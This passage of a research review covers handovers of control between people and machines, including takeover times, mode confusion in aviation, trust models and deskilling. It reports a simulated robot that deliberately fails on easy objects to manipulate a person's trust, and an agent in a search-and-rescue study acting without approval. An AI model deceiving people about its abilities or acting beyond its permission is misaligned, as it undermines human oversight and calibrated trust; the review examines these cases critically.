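A driver can stay in lane without knowing the position and speed of every nearby car, so these are not minimum times for a safe takeover. Changing lanes requires more of this knowledge, because a driver who misjudges the speed of a car behind may pull out in front of it.

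Someone who takes over from a software agent may have even more to catch up on. Lou and colleagues point out that these agents can revise their plans as they work, so what the user understood at the last check may no longer be true.

### Taking control

Some researchers time this step until the driver touches the controls or presses a button. Others time it until the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10 per cent of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) prefer the second measure in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite evidence that the time to get hands and feet ready barely changes between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex.

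The largest set of measurements comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It covers the time from a request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average of 520 mean times was 2.72 seconds, and the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

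| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound alerts each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. The first row reflects that drivers who have more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a longer takeover time can be a sign of care.

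Average takeover times also obscure how slow some drivers are. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent. A system designed around an average of about 3 seconds would give many of them too little time. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread (r = 0.82), so a distracting activity both delays the typical driver and makes the slowest drivers harder to plan for.

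Times may differ in real cars. From manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis.

### Driving well again

After the first input, the driver still has to recover normal control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues measured this recovery in *Transition to manual* (2014), using a simulator and 37 drivers. The automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, more than ten times the average takeover time. After the first ten seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the switch had come on schedule. Merat and colleagues credit predictability, but drivers in the unscheduled switches had just been looking away from the road, which could also explain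 the difference.

How long drivers take to stabilize after a handover depends on what researchers count as stable. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that speed and weaving settled within eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. It also cites a study in which some drivers braked, which meets the usual definition of taking over, but could do nothing further to avoid a collision.

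Wang and Zhou studied the first seconds of handovers on real roads using the time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, but roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

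The time to collision keeps falling because light braking is not enough to reverse it. Its rate of change is

d(TTC)/dt = −1 + s · b / c²,

where b is how much more strongly the driver's car is slowing than the car ahead. The value rises only when b exceeds c²/s. A driver 25 metres behind another car and closing at 5 metres per second has 5 seconds left and must brake by more than 1 metre per second squared relative to the car ahead. At half that, the driver is braking but the time to collision still falls by half a second every second.

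The 78.5 per cent figure somewhat overstates the danger. A car that is still closing a gap will usually get nearer before the danger eases, whoever is driving. Across all 3,827 takeovers that allowed the comparison, the share was 62.5 per cent. Wang and Zhou also could not observe what would have happened if the automation had stayed on, so they cannot show that the handovers themselves reduced safety.

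### Mode confusion in the cockpit

A person can also be wrong about which party, or which setting of the machine, is in control. This is called mode confusion, and much of what researchers know about it comes from Nadine Sarter and David Woods's studies of aviation. In an experiment published in 1994, they asked airline pilots to fly a simulated trip with events that tested how well they understood the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. The pilots could operate the system in routine conditions, but they had gaps in their understanding and sometimes lost track of what it was doing. These problems could matter in an unusual situation with little time.

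Sarter and Woods explained the problem further in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Simple machines change mode only when an operator tells them to, so the typical error is to do something that would have been right in another mode. Cockpit computers can also change mode on their own, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. A pilot who set everything correctly may miss the change and fail to step in. In that case, the machine has started a role switch, or changed how it will use the lead, and the person carries on without noticing.

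Giving an automated system a command meant for a different mode can also be fatal. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. A leading explanation is that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode where the same dial setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the next few minutes in its 2012 final report. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode that lacks the normal protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

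The captain was on a rest break. The co-pilot who was flying announced almost at once that he had the controls, a fast takeover by the measure used in the driving studies. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The speed readings recovered within about a minute. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid and silenced the warning. The warning came back when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set it off. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

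Mode confusion is only part of the explanation. The pilots knew that the autopilot was off, and one of them called out the change to alternate law. But they never recognised the stall, which is a failure of situation awareness. There was also some confusion over which pilot was leading. About a minute and a half into the emergency, the second co-pilot took priority with his control stick, and the first took it back almost immediately without announcing it.

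### Role switches in the chess study

In these cases the machine gave up control at a moment the crew or driver had not chosen. The chess players studied by Nargund and colleagues could choose when to switch between the hand and brain roles, but their expected loss of move quality was 28.8 per cent higher on turns when they switched.

The players' partner was Maia, a chess program trained to imitate human play, including mistakes. Maia played at a rating of 1500, while the players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Nobody told them how good Maia was, so they had to work it out during the game. They won 13 games, lost 4 and drew 4, but on average they rated their trust in Maia as only middling.

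A webcam tracked where people looked. Their gaze was more scattered before a switch than on other turns. Its entropy, a measure of how unpredictably it moved, averaged 5.04 before a switch and 4.78 on other turns, and its vertical spread was 633 pixels compared with 563. Signs of surprise in their faces did not differ.

Besides wanting the AI to narrow down their options, the players gave several reasons for switching:

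- **Limiting the damage.** Some took the brain role to stop the AI from moving a valuable piece.
- **Saving time.** One player short of time went back to the hand role because the brain role meant "double thinking", about both the position and what the AI would do. Another chose the brain role because the AI moved quickly.
- **Testing the partner.** One player took the hand role on an obvious move to see whether the AI would notice a piece under threat.

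Some players' opinions of the AI changed sharply. One became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose.

The switch itself could have caused the worse moves, because choosing a role takes thought and a player who has just changed roles must fit their plan to a different half of the decision. But a hard position could also lead a player both to switch and to play badly. The score for how critical a position was did not clearly differ before switches, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. The score was an estimated 19 per cent higher before switches, and the standard error gives a 95 per cent interval from about 5 per cent lower to 49 per cent higher.

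Their classifier gives reason to suspect that the position did matter. A version given only the board position scored 0.51 on PR-AUC, the measure used earlier, not far below the full version's 0.56. A version given only gaze and timing scored 0.42, close to guessing. Something about the position therefore helped to predict switches, even though the score for how critical the position was did not clearly capture it. An AI blunder could also have worsened the position and prompted the switch.

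Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning roles at random on some turns and comparing the moves that follow. Until someone does, the 28.8 per cent is better read as evidence that switches and trouble occur together than as evidence that switches cause trouble. The classifier is also too inaccurate to switch roles automatically. At its chosen setting, only about half of the switches it predicted were correct, and it missed 44 per cent of the moments that led to a switch.

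### Earlier and clearer warnings

The obvious remedy is to warn people sooner. In the experiments reviewed by Liang and colleagues, the recommended warnings ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, people took over in 2.65 seconds, which left about 6 seconds to spare. But in eight of the ten experiments averaged, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the best warning time could be longer.

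Drivers may take very early warnings for false alarms, so Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. Someone likely to need 3 seconds might get 9 seconds' warning. They expect results to improve as the warning gets longer and then slowly decline, but they have not measured this. The approach also works only if the car can predict several seconds ahead that it will need help, so it doesn't help when a sensor suddenly fails.

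The form of the warning matters too. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites evidence that alerts work better when they engage more than one sense. Telling drivers what to do shortened takeover times, and telling them more about the hazard improved their situation awareness, measured by eye movements. Such information might have helped the drivers in the Department for Transport study, who mostly looked at the road and the speedometer and seemed unsure where to find out why they had to take over.

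### Staged transfer

A system can also hand over control in steps. Bazilinskyy and colleagues tried staged warnings with eight professional driving examiners in Dutch traffic jams. The examiners sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a video view of the road, while a hidden driver simulated the automation. Before a tunnel, an orange screen signaled them to take over, and it turned red if they did not. Only 4 of the 34 urgent requests followed an unanswered milder one, but the study had no comparison group without staged warnings.

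Control can pass gradually if the car blends its steering with the driver's for a few seconds. This should help a driver who is not yet holding the lane steadily, but the steering motor would also resist a sudden swerve around an obstacle. Neither method may be enough in some emergencies. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites researchers who found stabilisation almost impossible in certain situations and recommended that the car stop by itself without involving the driver.

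### Showing and confirming who leads

Displays that show who is leading are meant to prevent mode confusion. In the Dutch study, the screen was white when the participant was in charge and blue when the automation was. Nobody compared it with another display, so its effect on mode confusion is unknown. In a 2007 eye-tracking study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator watched basic flight readings far more than the mode display and, despite that display, often failed to notice when the automation changed mode.

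Some handovers require the new leader to confirm the switch before it takes effect. The Dutch examiners had to press two buttons on the steering wheel at once, which makes an accidental switch unlikely. At one of the two sites in the Department for Transport study, participants had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, while at the other they only had to use the wheel or pedals. The sites also used different simulators, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the spoken confirmation.

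Confirmation establishes that someone accepts the lead, but not that they understand the situation, as the co-pilot's prompt announcement on Air France 447 showed. It can also hinder the person taking over. Most of the drivers who braked or steered in Wang and Zhou's recordings had begun before the automation disengaged, and a car that waited for them to press a button would have interfered with their braking or steering. Confirmation therefore suits a planned handover, such as leaving a motorway, better than an emergency.

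## What switching does to trust

A driver who has just had to take over from an automated car may watch it more closely from then on, or stop using the automation altogether. Either reaction can be sensible, depending on how good the automation is. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that designers should aim for calibrated trust, or trust that matches how reliable the other party is in the situation at hand. It uses "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. In an example from *The more you know* (2019), a distrustful driver keeps control even though the automation could drive more safely and efficiently.

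### Measuring trust

Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used Muir's questionnaire, in which people rate how predictable a robot is, how far they can count on it to do its job, how well it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. The average of these ratings gives a score from 1 to 7.

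Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) used two measures of reliance. The agreement percentage is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's answer. The switch percentage is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. (This is a switch of answer, not of lead.) Suppose someone agrees with the AI on 80 of 100 cases from the start and adopts its answer on 5 of the other 20. The agreement percentage is 85, but the switch percentage is only 25. The switch percentage is the better guide to trust because only the 20 initial disagreements required any.

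Users' trust ratings broadly agree with how often they adopt the AI's answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the correlation between the two ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations compare averages for each level of trust, so they would overstate how well a rating predicts what one person does next. Inappropriate reliance was more common when trust was very high or very low.

Neither measure by itself shows whether trust is calibrated. A radiologist who accepts 95 per cent of a program's diagnoses could be rejecting only correct ones. One also needs to know when the program was right, or at least how likely it was to be right. The 2020 experiment came closer to measuring calibration by varying the AI's confidence. People who could see the confidence score followed the AI more when the score was above 80 per cent, while people who could not see it followed the AI about equally often at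 every level.

### What a switch reveals

Every takeover gives the person and the machine some evidence about each other. When the machine signals that it needs help, the person learns that it has reached a limit and that it can detect this limit. When the person overrides the machine, its software can treat the override as a sign of distrust, although she may only have seen something its sensors missed.

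The reason for a switch also affects trust. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) cites a study by Luo of automated vehicles, in which problems inside the system, such as a failed sensor, reduced trust more than outside ones, such as roadworks. A car might therefore lose less trust if it explains why it is handing over control.

An override also prevents people from learning what the system would have done. If a driver brakes before the car does, she never finds out whether the car would have braked. Someone with too little trust can keep intervening and so never see the successes that would change her mind. Someone with too much trust will lower it only if she notices a failure. Designers could give distrustful drivers some of the evidence they miss by showing them, after an override, what the car had been about to do.

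### A model of trust over time

Chen and colleagues built these effects into a robot's planning software. Their robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object. The team scored points for each success and lost points for a spill or a breakage, while an intervention scored zero:

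| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of success at which letting it continue breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | +1 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | +2 | −4 | 67% |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 75% |

The model represents trust as a single number, θ, which changes after each object:

θ_new = α · θ_old + β + random noise.

The values of α and β depend on what has just happened. Chen and colleagues estimated them using 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust after each object. Success raised trust. Failure lowered it, and lowered it more when trust had been high. After an intervention, trust stayed the same or fell slightly, which fits the point about lost evidence.

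Some invented values with the same pattern show how the rule works. Let α = 0.8 and β = 1.4 after a success, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 after a failure, and ignore the noise. A person who starts at 3 moves to 0.8 × 3 + 1.4 = 3.8 after one success and to 0.8 × 3.8 + 1.4 = 4.44 after another. The table adds a third success and one failure, in two different orders:

| | Start | After object 1 | After object 2 | After object 3 | After object 4 |
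|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure comes last | 3 | 3.8 | 4.44 | 4.95 | 2.98 |
| Failure comes first | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.44 |

In this example, one late failure cancels the trust gained from three successes. An early failure leaves final trust higher than a late one does, but average trust lower (3.3 against 4.0). Chen and colleagues cite work by Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to dramatically lower trust than late ones. The example matches that finding for average trust but not for final trust, so a study's conclusion could depend on when it measures trust.

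Trust then affects whether the person lets the robot continue. A person who trusts the robot more thinks it is more likely to succeed, which raises the expected score, v. The model turns v into a probability of letting the robot continue, 1/(1 + e^−v). For the wine glass, a person who puts the chance of success at 60 per cent has an expected score of −1.8 and lets the robot continue 14 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, the expected score is +1.8 and the person lets the robot continue 86 per cent of the time.

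The robot cannot observe trust directly, so its software keeps a probability for each of seven levels of trust and updates these probabilities after every move. It then picks the sequence of actions with the best expected total score. A planner that ignored trust started with the glass because it was worth the most. The trust-aware planner started with the bottles, where the person had nothing to lose by waiting, and left the glass until last.

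In an online experiment with 201 people, the trust-aware order reduced interventions by 54 per cent for the can and 31 per cent for the glass. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 100 and 71 per cent. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the benefit came from attempting the risky object at a better time. The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention was a mistake and more trust always helped. The evidence that trust drives interventions is also weaker than these results suggest, because the model with trust fitted people's choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), despite having at least three more parameters.

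Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times out of ten and could also fail on purpose. The robot reached for the can first to gauge how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This strategy scored −1.36 on average over 10,000 simulated runs, against −1.65 for a planner that maximised trust.

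The example shows that more trust isn't always better, but the person's trust still ends up poorly calibrated. They are rightly wary of the robot near the glass but wrongly wary of it near the bottles, because a single number represents their trust in both cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too crude. The person might also discover the deception. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on human partners in which people kept relying on a capable partner who made occasional mistakes but quickly withdrew when they inferred deception. The arm in the table-clearing study could not speak, but a robot that can speak should simply tell the person that it is bad with glasses.

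### Robots that lead or yield

A robot may have a better plan for a task than the person working with it. It may lose the person's trust if it always follows its own plan, but the team does worse if it always follows the person's. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had the robot estimate how willing its partner was to follow, then decide whether to lead.

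Adaptability is the probability that a person who disagrees with the robot will switch to its goal. The robot considers five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five are equally likely at first, its average estimate is 0.5. If the robot then moves towards its own goal and the person clearly keeps steering towards another, the robot uses Bayes' rule to weight each value by the chance that a person with that adaptability would insist, which is one minus the value. The average falls to 0.25, and to about 0.17 if the person insists again. If the person had followed the robot the first time, the average would have risen to 0.75.

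The person steered with a joystick, but only the robot moved the arm, so its software could have ignored the joystick. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, had used the same idea for tasks in which both parties act on the world. When two parties carry a table, for example, a robot that pushes against a stubborn partner makes no progress and has to yield to finish the task. Nothing in the joystick task forced the robot to yield, so Nikolaidis and colleagues had to add a penalty for disagreement. Reaching the better goal earned 11 points and the other goal 10, and each step of disagreement took off up to 0.32. The extra point was worth about three steps of disagreement at the maximum penalty.

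In the experiment, 51 people cleared two bottles from a table three times. Each chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then defined the other one as the better choice. One group had a robot that always went for the better bottle, another had one that followed the person, and the third had the adaptive robot. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people went for the better bottle on the last attempt, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed them ever changed their minds.

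People rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than for the robot that always insisted. The rating did not differ significantly from the obedient robot's, though a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Surprise may explain some of the lower trust in the insistent robot, because Nikolaidis and colleagues warned only the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs.

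### Agreeing with the user or correcting them

AI advisers face a similar conflict. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a user who ignores the AI when confident and otherwise follows its advice with probability r. They set

r = 1 − d,

where d is the share of confident cases in which the AI's answer differs from the user's. Suppose that on the cases where the user is unsure, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and the user 50 per cent. If the AI contradicts the user on 10 per cent of the confident cases, r is 0.9 and the two together get 77 per cent of the unsure cases right. If it contradicts the user on 30 per cent, r falls to 0.7 and they get 71 per cent, even if the AI was right every time it disagreed.

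Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one model cannot be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them, so they train two. The aligned model learns to reproduce people's answers, mainly on cases where people are confident. The complementary model learns to give the correct answer, mainly on cases where people are not confident. The software cannot detect how confident the user is, so for each case it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident.

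The test used 4,054 images of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. The users were simulated from 4,644 answers people gave in a pilot study. Alone, the simulated users were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

| AI adviser | AI alone | User with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
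| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, chosen by their own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |
| Two models, chosen by the user's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |

Users did worse with the agreeable model than alone, because they trusted it and followed its bad advice on the dogs. Switching between models gave users their best result, 6 percentage points above the standard model. But the two models would have scored 82.6 per cent without the user, so the best policy in this test was to give the AI the lead. In Amin and colleagues' setup, the user always makes the final decision and only the adviser changes.

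The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the user never accepts advice when confident, which means that correcting a confident mistake can only reduce trust. Real people sometimes change their minds, and then the aligned model would do harm by confirming their errors. The trust it earns isn't calibrated either, because r depends on how often the AI agrees with the user, not on how often it is right. An experiment would need to test whether real users still follow the AI once they learn that it sometimes just repeats their own view.

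### Does frequent switching make trust unstable?

*Human–AI Handovers* proposes a "trust-whiplash index", which counts how often users swing between too much and too little reliance after a role switch, and which designers are supposed to keep low. The index is based on the assumption that switching can unsettle trust, but none of the framework's ten propositions tests this, and there seem to be no published measurements of the index. It would also be hard to calculate from the minimal log that the paper recommends. The log records who led and what each party did, but not whether the AI was right, and without that information one can't tell too much reliance from the right amount.

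The closest measurements come from the table-clearing study, where people rated their trust after each object. They show little sign that switching makes trust swing sharply. Failures lowered trust, while interventions left it roughly unchanged. With the invented values used earlier, alternating successes and failures would eventually make trust alternate between 2 and 3. If interventions replaced the failures and each lowered trust by 0.1, trust would settle at about 6.6 and hardly move. On this model, switching looks harmful to trust mainly because switches tend to happen when something has gone wrong. The chess players' sharp changes of opinion about their AI partner fit this explanation, since at least one followed a bad move.

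Some changes in reliance are reasonable. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues describe a developer who relies on a coding assistant, checks its work more carefully after finding errors, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. Researchers could test whether switching itself unsettles trust by keeping the machine's accuracy constant, varying how often the lead changes, and measuring both trust and reliance.

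### Who starts the switch

When the system starts a switch, the person has to work out why, which she doesn't have to do when she starts it herself. Her conclusion probably depends on whether the system is giving up the lead or taking it. Asking for help can make a machine look weak or honest about its limits. Taking the lead against someone's wishes is more likely to look like disobedience, as may have happened with the robot that always insisted on its own bottle.

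Kroon's *Put Words into Action* (2025) studied whether an AI agent could repair trust by giving authority back. Thirty people led a simulated search-and-rescue mission, and about a third of the way through, an agent started acting without their approval. It then promised to do better. In one of the two groups, it also lowered its own level of automation and let the person restrict its cooperation with a second agent. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but a study this small could reliably detect only a large effect, so returning authority may still help a little.

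Who starts a correction may also affect trust in other people. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) compares three arrangements: an expert adviser working without AI, one working with an AI that steps in proactively, and one working with an AI that steps in reactively. The hypothesis is that clients who see an AI check the expert's work will credit the advice partly to the AI or to the pair, even when the final advice is the same. If so, a doctor could lose a patient's trust by letting the patient see a program correct her. That would give the doctor a reason to keep the lead when the program should have it.

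## What switching does to skill

Trust affects whether a person takes the lead back from a machine, and skill affects how well she then does the work. Long before today's AI, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation wears skill away. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about people who run industrial plants from a control room.

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible and leave them the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But taking over requires practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Operators who have only watched for a long time may control the plant like novices again. They also find it harder to recall what they know about it, because memory depends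 on use. And they usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary day does. The pilots of Air France 447, for example, had to fly by hand because the speed readings had failed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument combines three problems that can occur separately. A person may be out of touch with the task because she has not been following it, may have lost a skill she once had, or may never have acquired it. A pilot returning from a rest break may be out of touch but highly skilled, while a trainee may follow every step on the screen without being able to do any of them. Bainbridge mentions a concern that operators at the time were relying on what they had learned from manual control, which later generations would not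 get the chance to learn.

### Losing touch with the task

Drivers need several seconds to rebuild their picture of the traffic. According to Bainbridge, plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. She also cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it.

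One possible remedy is to give people the task back for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while monitoring an automated system that handled engine status. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had monitored poorly did so. The remaining participants left it automated throughout.

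All the groups noticed few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups given ten minutes of manual control noticed significantly more afterward. The second group's rule gave people the task because they were doing badly, which is the reverse of giving the lead to whoever is better.

In a later experiment, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) had 54 students complete four 25-minute sessions. Half of them regularly took over for five minutes after about 20 minutes of automation. These students caught more malfunctions and reacted faster while they had the task, but the improvement did not carry over once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the 1996 benefit may not be robust. Jones had only nine people in each combination of group and automation reliability, so the experiment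 could easily have missed a small lasting benefit.

Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) pooled 35 studies in which the system or the user could change the level of automation. Being able to change the level modestly improved safety measures such as situation awareness and recovery from failures, compared with fixed automation or manual control (g of about 0.30, interval 0.05 to 0.55). This average covers many kinds of switching, so it provides little evidence on whether scheduled manual periods work.

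### Losing a skill once held

Tests of airline pilots have given mixed results. Gillen (2010) asked 30 of them to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they flew all five below the standard for an American airline transport licence. Without results from an earlier test, we cannot tell how much their skill had declined. Their overconfidence is still a problem for adaptable switching, because a pilot who overrates her skill may take control when she should not.

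*Flying the Needles* (2016) compared 126 short-haul and long-haul pilots on a manual instrument approach. Accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice, and the paper concludes that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. By contrast, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found instrument scanning and hand-flying largely intact in 16 airline pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots' reasoning and troubleshooting had suffered more. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade, but reasoning and troubleshooting may fade first.

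The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor keeps the lead. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, after which it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

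Nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, so something else could have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues name several candidates:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres took more patients from the waiting list, and the number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382.
- They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the busier doctors were rushing.
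- The biggest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but it could not account for unrecorded differences. Another reason for caution is that the detection rate with AI, 25.3 per cent, was also below the rate before AI arrived. This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

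A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages are not directly comparable.

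| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. But for the experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, which would be almost as large as the Polish one.

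Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors had kept their skill but got into the habit of looking less carefully, and carried that habit into the days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect over-reliance, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Frequent switching would then be a problem, because people who alternate between working with and without AI would never get out of the habit. A trial could test this explanation by assigning some doctors to alternate daily and others to work without AI for months at a time.

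### Never acquiring the skill

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment from the AI company Anthropic on learning at work. It involved 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

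The AI group scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the group without AI (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). That is about 15 per cent of the total, although the paper gives 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into and fixed more errors. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

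Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had worked:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then came to rely on it for all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
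| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people in the second row effectively switched roles partway through. They worked out much of the first task themselves but handed the second to the AI, and they did badly on the quiz largely because they mastered none of the second task's concepts. The seven who asked only about concepts kept the lead throughout and fixed their own errors. They learned more and took only 2.5 minutes longer than the people who delegated everything.

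These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning. The experiment also measured knowledge right after a short session, not skill months later. The assistant was GPT-4o, an older model used through chat. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents that do the work without the user having to come up with questions.

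*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website for programming practice and contests that does not enforce limits on AI. The study also recorded who qualified for two major competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit a pattern in which programmers who used AI to supplement their practice qualified, while those who used it to replace practice did not. But talent or motivation could affect both how people use AI and whether they qualify.

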